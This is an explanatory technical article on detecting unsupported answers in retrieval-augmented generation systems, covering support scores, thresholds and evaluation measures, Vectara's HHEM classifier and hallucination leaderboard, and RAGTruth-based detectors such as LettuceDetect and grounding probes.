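# Detecting unsupported answers after generation in retrieval-augmented systems: scores, warnings and withholding

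## What a detector checks once an answer has been written

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer with those passages in its prompt. Search assistants and workplace knowledge tools use RAG because it lets a model draw on material that is newer or more specialised than its training data. The answer can still contain claims that the passages do not support, which researchers usually call hallucinations. To find them, developers add a detector, a second model that reads the passages and the finished answer and judges whether the passages support the answer. The detector only makes this judgment, so someone has to decide whether the system will show a doubtful answer, attach a warning, edit it or withhold it.

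### One question, from search to screen

Niu, Wu and colleagues (*RAGTruth*, 2024) collected nearly 18,000 answers that six language models wrote from supplied text, and hired annotators to mark every part of an answer that the text did not support. One of the questions the models answered was how to prepare for an ultrasound.

In this example, the system first retrieves three passages. One recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and between 24 and 30 weeks for the best pictures. The generator, instructed to use only the passages, then writes a list of tips. The first tip, to wait until at least 17 weeks to learn the baby's sex, matches the passage. The second, to book a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures", merges the two ranges, and the annotators marked it as a conflict with the source.

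In a live system, the detector would now read the passages, the question and the answer, and return a support score between 0 (unsupported) and 1 (supported). If the score is 0.3 and the operator has set a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the answer. The system can then show the answer anyway, warn the user with a notice or highlight, edit the answer (here, by changing the range to 24 to 30 weeks), or withhold it and show a refusal or standard message instead. If the system withholds the answer, the user also loses the sound advice about week 17. If it gives only a general warning, the user cannot tell which tip is doubtful. How well these responses work depends largely on whether the detector gives one verdict for the whole answer or marks particular words. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) distinguishes these as answer-level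 and span-level methods.

### Why retrieval leaves unsupported claims behind

Nothing in this arrangement forces the generator to use only information from the passages. The passages are added to the prompt as text, and the model predicts each next word from both that text and its training. In the ultrasound case, the right information was in the prompt and the model garbled it. In other cases, the passages lack the answer and the model supplies one anyway. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the passages held enough information to answer them. When they didn't, every model tested often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The models still made errors when the passages held enough information.

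A generator can also find the right source and add details that the source does not support. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding, then asked follow-up questions. They required citations for factual claims wherever the subject allowed. Even the strongest set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. In one example, a model cited a real paper for the claim that SimpleQA, a set of test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

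Stronger models do not necessarily stay closer to the documents. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ten documents for each of 47 scientific questions. A judge model found that the documents supported only about 56% of the claims in GPT-5.5's answers and about 55% in Claude Opus 4.7's, although about 90% of the documents that GPT-5.5 cited were relevant. They conclude that the models picked out the right papers and then wrote mostly from memory. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the prompt asked for a synthesis without requiring the models to keep to the documents' wording, and a single judge did all the scoring.

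Stricter instructions can stop a generator from answering when its passages are off-topic. In one experiment, reported in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a generator was told to answer only from its context. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. Following the instruction also reduced accuracy, since the same model was about six points more accurate with no passages than with those found by an ordinary search. Such an instruction also does little to prevent the ultrasound error, where the model used the passage but misreported it.

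### Supported and true are different properties

A claim is supported if it follows from the passages, whether or not it is true. Researchers have long distinguished support from truth. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), for example, uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the facts.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) cites a reversal in American law that shows the difference clearly. For four decades, courts followed the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision and deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. In 2024 the Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. A user might now ask whether courts must still defer.

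| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The passages support it | Search finds a 2025 summary of *Loper Bright*. Answer: courts no longer have to defer. | Search finds a 2019 legal guide. Answer: courts must defer. |
| The passages do not support it | Search finds the 2019 guide. Answer, from the model's memory: the Court ended deference in 2024. | Search finds the 2025 summary. Answer: courts must defer. |

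A detector's score separates the rows of this table but not the columns. The answer copied from the 2019 guide is wrong but deserves a high support score, while the answer from memory is right but deserves a flag. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note both effects in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, their survey of detection methods. When the retrieved documents are outdated or incomplete, a detector may pass errors and flag accurate statements. Even a more accurate detector of this kind could not catch errors in the source, because nothing in its input shows that the guide is out of date.

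Generators often copy such errors. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, and counted how often one outdated document turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. This happened with GPT-5.5 on 74 of 83 medical questions. Two smaller models lost 30% and 37% of their correct medical answers when the prompt merely contained the document, and 66% and 75% when it told them to follow the document over their prior knowledge. Instructions that keep answers close to the passages should raise support scores, but they also lead models to repeat more of the passages' errors. The researchers planted the outdated documents, so these figures do not measure how often an ordinary search would return one.

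People disagree about whether answers in the lower left cell of the table, true but unsupported, are errors at all. One answer in RAGTruth explained that sesame milk is made by grinding the seeds to a powder and mixing it with liquid. The annotator labelled this a hallucination, noting that it "might be correct" but that the passages do not directly state the method (reproduced in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, 2026). Niu and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a model's memory is often outdated on details and that RAG applications usually forbid facts without a reference. They also tagged such spans separately so that others could apply a laxer rule.

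*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares two prompts for a judge model that checks answers against a reference answer. One prompt counts any claim absent from the reference as a hallucination, while the other counts only contradictions and specific details that are verifiably false. The sesame milk sentence would probably fail under the first and pass under the second, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which rule produced the labels. Under the strict rule, which RAGTruth follows, an answer is unsupported if it contains even one claim that the passages do not support, even if that claim is true.

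### Five ways to produce a support score

Entailment classifiers check whether the answer follows from the passages. They are fairly small models that researchers train on pairs of texts labeled by whether one follows from the other. They need only the passages and the answer, so they work with any generator. One example is HHEM, from the company Vectara. Its open version takes under 1.5 seconds on a desktop processor to check a passage and answer totaling about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it is much faster on a graphics processor.

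Token-level span detectors estimate, for each token in the answer, whether the passages support it. The system can highlight the doubtful words or score the whole answer by its most doubtful token. Training requires answers in which people have marked the exact unsupported words, and this marking is slow and expensive. Running the detector takes little compute. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, timed two sizes of one such detector, LettuceDetect, at 53 and 81 milliseconds per answer on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They warn that detectors of this type rely on surface evidence and can miss invented content in a fluent paraphrase.

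A developer with no training data can prompt a general language model to act as judge. The simplest prompt is a single yes-or-no question. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) ask the judge whether the source supports a claim and compute the score as P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), where P is the probability the judge assigns to each word as its reply. More elaborate judges split the answer into separate claims and check each one, and the score is the share of claims that pass. Michaels and Johnson obtained their 56% and 55% this way. Rathmayr and colleagues got a yes-or-no reading from a small judge in about 41 milliseconds on a separately rented machine. A judge that writes out claims and verdicts takes longer, especially when the answer is long, and a large commercial model adds a fee for every call.

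Repeated sampling needs no annotated data and, in its basic form, no access to the retrieved passages. The system gives the generator the same prompt several times and compares the answers, on the theory that a model repeats what it has grounds for and varies what it makes up. Niu and colleagues tested one such method, SelfCheckGPT, by drawing three extra answers for each one they checked. Semantic entropy, which measures how far the sampled answers differ in meaning, takes five to ten times as much computation as writing one answer, or seconds per question, according to earlier work cited by Rathmayr and colleagues. Alansari and Luqman point out that an overconfident model can give the same wrong answer every time. In a RAG system, a claim that the generator reliably recalls from training would look just as consistent, whether or not the passages contain it.

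A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect unsupported answers from a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Most probes use the generator's own hidden states, so they don't work with commercial models whose internals are closed, and a new generator needs a new probe. Rathmayr and colleagues avoid this by running the passages and the finished answer through a second, open model and probing that one. They trained the probe on 15,090 annotated answers, and checking an answer takes 60 to 198 milliseconds on an A100, depending on the size of the second model.

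*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) compares detection methods mostly by the resources they need. Large-scale training requires a lot of annotated data, and outside judges are expensive to run. In a chat product, speed also matters because the user is waiting. A delay of less than a fifth of a second is hard to notice, but users will notice one of several seconds.

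### Measuring a detector on 100 answers

Suppose people check 100 answers by hand and find 20 unsupported. A detector with a fixed threshold then checks the same answers.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Supported answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Most of the usual measures come straight from these counts.

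| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all answers that are unsupported | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Recall: share of unsupported answers that the detector flags | 16 / 20 | 80% |
| False-alarm rate: share of supported answers that the detector flags | 8 / 80 | 10% |
| Precision: share of flagged answers that really are unsupported | 16 / 24 | 67% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) | 0.73 |
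| Balanced accuracy: average of the accuracy on unsupported and on supported answers | (80% + 90%) / 2 | 85% |

Plain accuracy would be 88% here, but a detector that never flags anything would score 80%. That detector's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

Precision depends on the proportion of answers that are unsupported as well as on the detector. Mulakkayala and colleagues ran a detector on 2,700 RAGTruth answers. It flagged 740 of the 943 unsupported answers and 176 of the 1,757 supported ones, so its recall was 78.5% and its false-alarm rate was 10.0%, almost the same as in the table. Its precision was higher, at 80.8%, because 35% of these answers were unsupported, compared with 20% in the table.

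If the operator withholds all 24 flagged answers, coverage, the share of questions for which the user receives an answer, falls to 76%. Only 4 of the 76 remaining answers are unsupported, but 8 supported answers are withheld too. If the operator shows the flagged answers with warnings instead, coverage stays at 100% and all 20 unsupported answers reach the user, 16 of them with a warning that the user may ignore.

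A lower threshold would produce fewer flags, reducing both recall and false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. Pairing every unsupported answer with every supported one gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs, and AUROC is the share in which the unsupported answer has the lower support score. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 orders 1,440 of the pairs correctly.

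AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Calibration depends on their values. A detector is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are supported, and likewise at every other score. The yes-or-no judge that Mulakkayala and colleagues used ranked individual claims well, with an AUROC of 0.881, but was poorly calibrated. Of the 2,584 claims it scored below 0.5, annotators had marked only 40% as unsupported, whereas with calibrated scores more than half would have been. An operator who set the threshold at 0.5, expecting to act only on claims that were more likely unsupported than not, would have acted mostly on supported claims.

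## HHEM: a classifier that scores an answer against its passages

Vectara, a company that sells a RAG platform to businesses, makes one of the most widely used entailment classifiers, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers had downloaded HHEM more than 3.5 million times by May 2025. Nine of the paper's ten authors worked at Vectara. Most public figures on HHEM's accuracy also come from the company, so much of what follows is Vectara's account of its own product.

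### Turning two texts into one number

HHEM performs natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The premise is the text taken as given, and the hypothesis is the text being checked. The premise entails the hypothesis if a reader who accepts the premise must also accept the hypothesis. In a RAG system, the retrieved passages are the premise and the generated answer is the hypothesis.

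Entailment is directional, so the order of the two texts matters. Vectara lists several scored pairs on the page for its open model, HHEM-2.1-Open.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I am in California | I am in United States | 0.647 |
| I am in United States | I am in California | 0.129 |
| The capital of France is Berlin | The capital of France is Paris | 0.011 |

Being in California implies being in the United States, but not the reverse, so HHEM's score drops when the two sentences are swapped. A developer who passed the texts in the wrong order would still get scores between 0 and 1, but they would measure whether the answer implies everything in the passages, which few good answers do.

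The Paris sentence is true, but it scores near zero because the premise contradicts it. The California sentence follows necessarily from its premise but scores only 0.647, so an operator with a threshold of 0.7 would flag it. Vectara reports a higher score, 0.897, for the less certain inference that a rider whose horse leaps over a wrecked plane is outdoors.

To compute the score, HHEM-2.1-Open places both texts in a fixed prompt that asks whether the hypothesis is true given the premise. According to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, a converted copy of the model, it has about 110 million parameters and consists of FLAN-T5-base, a small Google language model, with a classification layer on top. That layer produces one number for "consistent" (call it c) and one for "hallucinated" (call it h). The support score is

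e^c / (e^c + e^h),

which is 0.5 when the two numbers are equal and approaches 1 as c pulls ahead. The model writes no text, which keeps it fast.

### The versions from 1.0 to 2.3

Vectara built HHEM-1.0 on DeBERTa-v3-base, a Microsoft language model. Vectara said it trained the model first on natural language inference and then on pairs of texts labeled for factual consistency. The premise and hypothesis together were limited to 512 tokens. In RAG, several passages can easily exceed that limit, and an operator who cut them to fit might remove the sentence that supported the answer.

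| Version | Release | Base model | Input length | Languages | Speed, by Vectara's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | November 2023, open | DeBERTa-v3-base | 512 tokens | English | No figure |
| HHEM-2.0 | April 2024, platform only | Undisclosed | No fixed limit | English, French, German | Usually under 50 milliseconds |
| HHEM-2.1 | 2024, platform only | Undisclosed | No fixed limit | English; others not listed | 0.6 seconds for 4,096 tokens on a consumer graphics card |
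| HHEM-2.1-Open | 2024, open | FLAN-T5-base | No fixed limit, but less accurate on some long texts | English | Under 1.5 seconds for 2,000 tokens on a desktop processor |
| HHEM-2.3 | In use by late 2025, platform only | Undisclosed | Much longer than 2.1-Open's in practice | 11, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi | Faster than its predecessor; no figure |

HHEM-2.3 appears to be the latest version, and Vectara's documentation still named it in August 2026. The public repository, Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model*, still held a version 2 model in March 2026, so developers who run HHEM on their own machines are using a model from 2024.

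"No fixed limit" means only that the software accepts a long text. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* explains that Google trained T5 mostly on fairly short inputs, and that the open model can lose accuracy as the premise grows. On summaries of media interviews from the TofuEval test set, the open model's balanced accuracy was 71.6% when the premise had fewer than 4,608 characters and 62.6% when it had more. HHEM-2.3 stayed at about 78% for both. On a set of council meetings, however, both models did better on the longer texts.

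Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* uses a summary of a text about the film *Boyhood* to show progress between versions. The source text describes a boy named Mason growing up in Texas with divorced parents, and states when filming took place. The summary repeats the plot but adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor, neither of whom the source mentions.

HHEM-1.0 scored this summary at 0.9788, close to full support, while HHEM-2.1 scored it at 0.2576. With a threshold of 0.5, a system using HHEM-1.0 would have shown the summary without a warning, and one using HHEM-2.1 would have flagged it. Both texts fit within 512 tokens, so the longer input limit cannot explain the improvement. But Vectara chose the example to advertise the new version, and a single pair doesn't show how often HHEM-2.1 misses an invented credit.

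### A score that Vectara reads as a probability

In March 2024 Vectara added HHEM to its commercial platform under the name Factual Consistency Score. When a customer turns the score on, the platform returns it with each generated answer, and the customer decides how to use it. Vectara's launch post, *Automating Hallucination Detection*, suggests showing the score to users as a visual cue, which would be a form of warning. A customer could instead withhold low-scoring answers.

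Vectara describes the score as calibrated. In its documentation, *Hallucination evaluation*, a score of 0.95 means a 95% likelihood that the answer is free of hallucinations, and 0.40 means 40%. The launch post equates 0.98 with a 98% likelihood of "factual accuracy", which is misleading because the score measures whether the passages support the answer, not whether the answer is true.

Calibration is an extra step after training that maps a classifier's raw scores to the frequencies observed in labeled data. Raw scores tend to bunch near 0 and 1, even though the classifier is wrong more often than such scores imply. Vectara's *HHEM v2* gives an example in which calibration moved the peak at the low end from the lowest interval to the one between 0.1 and 0.2. For version 2.0, Vectara fitted the calibration to human labels for the summaries in RAGTruth and in the test portion of AggreFact,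 which combines several earlier datasets.

A correction that fits those summaries may not fit a customer's answers. Suppose that 25% of the answers in the calibration data were unsupported, but only 5% of the customer's are. Before scoring, the odds that an answer is supported are 3 to 1 in the calibration data and 19 to 1 for the customer. If HHEM separates supported answers from unsupported ones equally well in both places, correcting for this difference means multiplying the odds implied by each score by 19/3, or about 6.3. A score of 0.40 implies odds of 2 to 3, which become about 4.2 to 1, so about 81% of the customer's answers with that score would be supported.

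Vectara suggests starting with a threshold of 0.5 and adjusting it to the application. If the score is calibrated, this threshold flags the answers that are more likely unsupported than supported, which suits an operator who considers a missed error and a false alarm equally bad. For the customer in the example, though, an answer just below the threshold would have about an 86% chance of being supported. Checking a few hundred of one's own answers by hand would reveal such a mismatch. Withholding answers at the default threshold without this check seems unwise.

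Vectara makes the calibration claim for its commercial score. It describes the output of its open model, HHEM-2.1-Open, more loosely, with 0 meaning no support and 1 meaning full support. Developers using the open model therefore have even less reason to read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the answer is supported.

### Which claim failed, and how badly

HHEM returns a single score for an answer, whether it has one sentence or ten. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* points out that commercial detectors such as Vectara's produce only this score. An operator who receives 0.2576 for the *Boyhood* summary knows that something is probably unsupported, but not that the problem is in the first sentence and the plot description is sound.

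That first sentence also has two different problems. It credits Linklater with directing *Boyhood*, which is true but unsupported, and Taylor with writing it, which is false. A film website might publish the director's name but would want to remove the false writing credit, and it can't tell the two apart from a single score.

An HHEM score estimates whether an answer contains any error, not how many errors it contains or how serious they are. According to Vectara's documentation, an answer scoring 0.40 is more likely than not to contain "one or more factual inaccuracies, however minor". The score does not mean that 60% of the answer's claims are wrong.

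Two of Vectara's examples, based on a text about vaccines, show how much errors can vary in severity. In one, the summary says that the US Food and Drug Administration approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019, but the vaccine in the article was for Ebola. In the other, a misplaced "they" makes a forecast by scientists look like the agency's. Both summaries misreport the source and deserve a low score, but the first could badly mislead a reader about medicine, while the second mainly misidentifies who made the forecast.

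A developer who wants to know which claim failed can split the answer into claims and score each separately. Tamber and colleagues tested this, using Llama-3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to split the answers. HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy rose from 64.4% to 67.7% on RAGTruth summaries but fell from 69.4% to 60.9% on summaries of council meetings. Llama-3.3 is also more than 600 times the size of HHEM, so using it to split answers removes much of HHEM's advantage in speed and cost. A developer already paying to run Llama-3.3 could have it check the answer directly, which it did more accurately than HHEM in the same tests.

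### Vectara's comparisons with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and RAGAS

When Vectara launched HHEM, developers mostly used OpenAI's models as judges, and Vectara promoted HHEM as a cheaper and better alternative. Its figures for the open model come from three sets of human-labeled text, and the comparison uses the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the recall and balanced accuracy that Vectara published.

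| Test set | HHEM-2.1-Open: recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | GPT-4: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, summaries from its newest models | 68.5% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 76.6% | 73.8% |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 31.9% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 64.4% | 62.6% |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 54.4% | 66.9% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 74.1% |

Vectara concludes that HHEM outperforms GPT-4 on all three, but the margin on question answering is less than 0.2 percentage points. HHEM also had an advantage on RAGTruth because Vectara included RAGTruth's training portion in the model's training data, as Tamber and colleagues disclose. GPT-4's prompt contained no examples.

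The comparison with GPT-4 on RAGTruth summaries also depends heavily on which GPT-4 results one uses. Vectara measured a recall of 27.0% and a precision of 82.1%, but a few months earlier it had quoted 82.2% recall and 46.9% precision from the RAGTruth paper. Those earlier figures give GPT-4 an F1 of about 0.60, well above the 0.45 of HHEM-2.1-Open, so HHEM-2.1-Open outperforms GPT-4 only if one uses Vectara's own measurements. Vectara suspects that OpenAI's updates changed the model's behavior and argues that such swings make language models unreliable judges, which is a fair concern for anyone who relies on a hosted model.

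The card also wrongly lists HHEM-1.0's F1 on AggreFact as 90.47%, when the precision and recall beside it work out to about 69%. HHEM-2.1-Open, at 66.8%, was therefore slightly worse than HHEM-1.0 on this older material, but it was much better on RAGTruth, where HHEM-1.0 had found only 9% of the unsupported summaries.

Vectara reports that the closed HHEM-2.1 did better than the open one, with an F1 on RAGTruth over 30% higher than GPT-4's in relative terms. The only competitor it did not clearly beat was RAGAS using GPT-4. RAGAS splits an answer into claims and asks a language model to verify each. Vectara responded that RAGAS could take up to 35 seconds for a 4,096-token context, against 0.6 seconds for HHEM. This speed is a good reason to use HHEM in a live chat, but it matters little for a report that someone will read the next day.

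### Later tests of the open and commercial models

The 2025 comparison by Tamber and colleagues is less favorable to HHEM, despite their ties to Vectara. They tested it on four datasets against larger classifiers and newer language models. On whole summaries, HHEM-2.1-Open averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, reached 77.4% with its best prompt. On RAGTruth summaries, GPT-4o scored 85.1% and HHEM 64.4%.

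HHEM was the smallest model in the comparison and still beat several larger ones. It scored lowest, at 52.6%, on FaithBench, a set of summaries on which detectors disagree. However, HHEM's own outputs had helped to select that set. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current judges probably lead HHEM by more.

Vectara's model page lists an F1 of 44.8% for the same detector on RAGTruth summaries, while Tamber and colleagues report 67.1%. Both give a balanced accuracy of 64.4%. The F1 values differ because Tamber and colleagues average two F1 scores, one for finding unsupported summaries and one for finding supported ones. HHEM is good at finding supported summaries, which is easier because most summaries are supported. The lower figure is the better measure of how well it finds errors.

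There is little independent evidence on HHEM itself, but outside tests of comparable detectors have had similar results. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on several benchmarks. All five had an F1 above 0.8 on HaluEval, whose unsupported claims were deliberately generated with ChatGPT, and one reached 0.996. None reached 0.7 on answers with naturally occurring errors. F1 also fell by 0.09 to 0.23 for all five when the context exceeded 5,000 characters. An operator should therefore discount any accuracy figure based on deliberately planted errors, including a vendor's.

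HHEM-2.3 may be much better than HHEM-2.1-Open, the open model that outsiders can test. In Vectara's own comparison on RAGTruth summaries, HHEM-2.3 flagged at least 75.8% of the unsupported summaries in every length group, while the open model never flagged more than 37.7%. The median score for unsupported summaries was 0.063 or less under HHEM-2.3 but at least 0.643 under the open model, so most of them would have passed the open model at a threshold of 0.5.

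The size of this gap may be misleading. Vectara kept at least 1,000 samples in each length group, but RAGTruth's standard test portion has only 900 summaries, so the comparison must have included material from the training portion. Vectara has not disclosed whether HHEM-2.3 was trained on that material, as HHEM-2.1-Open was. If it was, it could score lower on new answers. Its roughly 78% balanced accuracy on the TofuEval interviews may be a better guide, although this figure also comes from Vectara, which sells HHEM-2.3 and gives the open model away.

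### The leaderboard and its detector's errors

Vectara also uses HHEM to rank language models by how often they hallucinate. Each model summarizes the same articles, HHEM scores the summaries, and the leaderboard reports the percentage scoring below 0.5. Vectara's *Measuring Hallucinations in RAG Systems* (November 2023) gave the first edition's rates as 3.0% for GPT-4, 3.5% for GPT-3.5 and 27.2% for Google's Palm-Chat. By August 2025, the best models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had rates between 0.6% and 1.1%, too close together to be very informative.

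In November 2025, Vectara replaced the roughly 1,000 original articles, whose median length was about 217 words, with more than 7,700 new ones. The new articles range from news stories to court documents and hardware manuals, and some run to 32,000 tokens. Vectara keeps them private, which should make it harder for developers to train models on them. The prompt forbids outside knowledge and inference, and limits each summary to 20% of the article's length.

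Rates rose sharply. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small and inexpensive Google model, had the lowest at 3.3%. Google's much more capable Gemini-3-pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. These figures are from the launch, and newer models have since replaced the leaders. Still, they show that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how closely it keeps to a source.

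Vectara attributes the higher rates to longer and harder articles, but a change of detector may also have contributed. The leaderboard's August 2025 page names HHEM-2.1 as the detector, and Tamber and colleagues specify the open version. Vectara's comparison of its two models names HHEM-2.3, so it is unclear when the company switched. If the old edition used a detector that missed most unsupported summaries, a more sensitive one would have raised the rates even on the same articles.

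The effect of a detector's errors is easy to calculate. Let b be the true share of unsupported summaries, r the detector's recall and f its false-alarm rate. The leaderboard will then report

b × r + (1 − b) × f.

Vectara's published percentages imply that 22.7% of the summaries in its RAGTruth test were unsupported. HHEM-2.1-Open flagged 31.9% of the unsupported summaries and 3.0% of the supported ones. A leaderboard based on those flags would have reported that 9.6% of the summaries were unsupported, less than half the true rate.

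False alarms matter more at the top of the ranking. A model that never wrote an unsupported summary would still have a reported rate of f. So Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's 3.3% could be mostly unsupported summaries or mostly false alarms, and the leaderboard doesn't show which.

The ranking of the models can stay the same despite these errors. If r and f are the same for every model, the reported gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by r − f. With HHEM-2.1-Open's figures on RAGTruth summaries, a true difference of 10 percentage points would shrink to about 2.9, but the better model would still rank higher. However, r and f may differ between models, which could change the ranking. One model may copy sentences almost word for word, while another paraphrases freely and triggers more false alarms. Length could matter too, because a longer summary gives both the generator and the detector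 more chances to make a mistake. In the first edition, average summary length ranged from 36 words for Google's Palm to 221 for Palm-Chat.

Article length raises a similar problem. Vectara found that hallucination rates generally increase with article length, but this could be because generators struggle with long texts or because the detector does. Vectara's published tests of HHEM-2.3 separate shorter texts from longer ones at cutoffs of 4,608 characters (roughly 1,100 tokens) or less, so they are weak evidence of its accuracy on a 32,000-token article.

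Refusals also affect the ranking because Vectara leaves them out of the hallucination rate. A model can therefore rank higher by declining to summarize the hardest articles. For this reason, Vectara also publishes each model's answer rate, and its chart of the top 25 includes only models that summarized at least 95% of the articles.

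## RAGTruth: several detectors on the same 2,700 answers

Accuracy figures for two detectors are hard to compare if they come from different answers labeled under different rules. RAGTruth, the source of the ultrasound example, lets researchers run many detectors on the same answers. In October 2026, Rathmayr and colleagues did this with the 2,700 answers in its test split. Their best detector, a combination of two methods, had an AUROC of 0.924, while an entailment classifier called MiniCheck had 0.663. The gap may not be the same on other material, because the leading detectors were trained on 15,090 other RAGTruth answers and MiniCheck was not. Precision may also be much lower in practice, because 34.9% of the test answers are unsupported, a higher share than in many current systems.

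### 17,790 answers with the unsupported words marked

Niu and colleagues wrote 2,965 prompts and gave each one to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023. The prompts cover three tasks. In question answering, the model answers an everyday question from three web passages. In data-to-text writing, it describes a restaurant or bar from a structured record and up to three customer reviews. In summarization, it condenses a news article.

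Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked each answer independently, and a third review settled large differences. The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained anything unsupported, and 78.8% of the time on which words were unsupported.

Some of the marks depend on rules that a detector could not guess. For example, if the outdoor seating field in a restaurant's record is empty, a model may write that the restaurant has no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues count this as unsupported, because an empty field means only that the information is missing. The rule is sensible, but a detector that has never seen it applied could easily pass such an answer.

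The annotators also missed errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* reports that re-annotation found unsupported text in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked nothing. One of these answers lists "100 passengers and 5 crew" as affected by an illness, but the figures in the source are 95 passengers and 5 crew. Under the original labels, a detector's catching this error would count as a false alarm.

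### LettuceDetect: a probability for every token

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained a token-level span detector on RAGTruth. They started from ModernBERT, an encoder model that computes a vector for each token of a text but does not generate text. The larger of their two versions has 396 million parameters.

One RAGTruth answer about quartiles says that the third quartile splits off the "highest 75%" of the data, but the passage says that it separates the lowest 75% from the highest 25%. During training, LettuceDetect receives the passages, the question and the answer as one sequence. The tokens in "highest 75%" are labeled 1 (unsupported), and the other answer tokens are labeled 0. The passages and the question have no labels, so they serve only as context for classifying the answer tokens.

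LettuceDetect computes the probability that each token in a new answer is unsupported, then joins neighboring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a span, which a system can highlight. Rathmayr and colleagues needed one score per answer, so they calculated a support score by subtracting the highest token probability from 1. If the highest probability is 0.7, the support score is 0.3.

Kovács and Recski report that the larger version has a recall of 78% and a precision of 80% on the test answers. That means it flags 736 of the 943 unsupported answers and about 179 of the 1,757 supported ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its verdict matches the annotators' on about 86% of answers, not far below the rate at which the annotators agreed with each other.

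LettuceDetect is less accurate at locating the error. Measured in characters, it finds 54% of the unsupported text, and 65% of what it highlights is unsupported. In summaries it finds only 35%, so a user who relied on the highlighting would miss most of the unsupported text.

### Grounding Probes: reading a model that did not write the answer

Rathmayr and colleagues call their method a Grounding Probe, and they call the open model that it relies on the observer. They tested four observers, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The probe computes its score in four steps:

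1. The system joins the passages, the question and the finished answer into one text and runs it through the observer once. The observer writes nothing.
2. At one layer near the middle of the observer, the system takes the hidden state of each answer token and averages them. The result is a single list of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the observer.
3. It rescales each number using the average and spread in the training data, then compresses the list to the 512 combinations of numbers that vary most across the training answers. This technique is called principal component analysis.
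4. A logistic regression multiplies each of the 512 values by a learned weight, adds them up with a constant, and converts the total z into a probability that the answer is unsupported, 1 / (1 + e^−z). The support score is one minus this probability.

The average leaves out the passage tokens because all six answers to a prompt share the same passages, whether or not the answers are faithful. In cross-validation on part of the training data, using the final layer instead of the middle layer lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08. The hidden state just before the answer begins gave an AUROC of about 0.52, close to guessing, as expected, since the observer has not yet processed the answer at that point.

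Compression matters because 15,090 answers are few enough for a probe to memorize. With the full list of numbers and default settings, the probe on the largest observer reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training answers but only 0.801 on the test answers. Compression raised the test AUROC to 0.894. Penalizing large weights more heavily worked slightly better still, so compression is just one way to limit overfitting.

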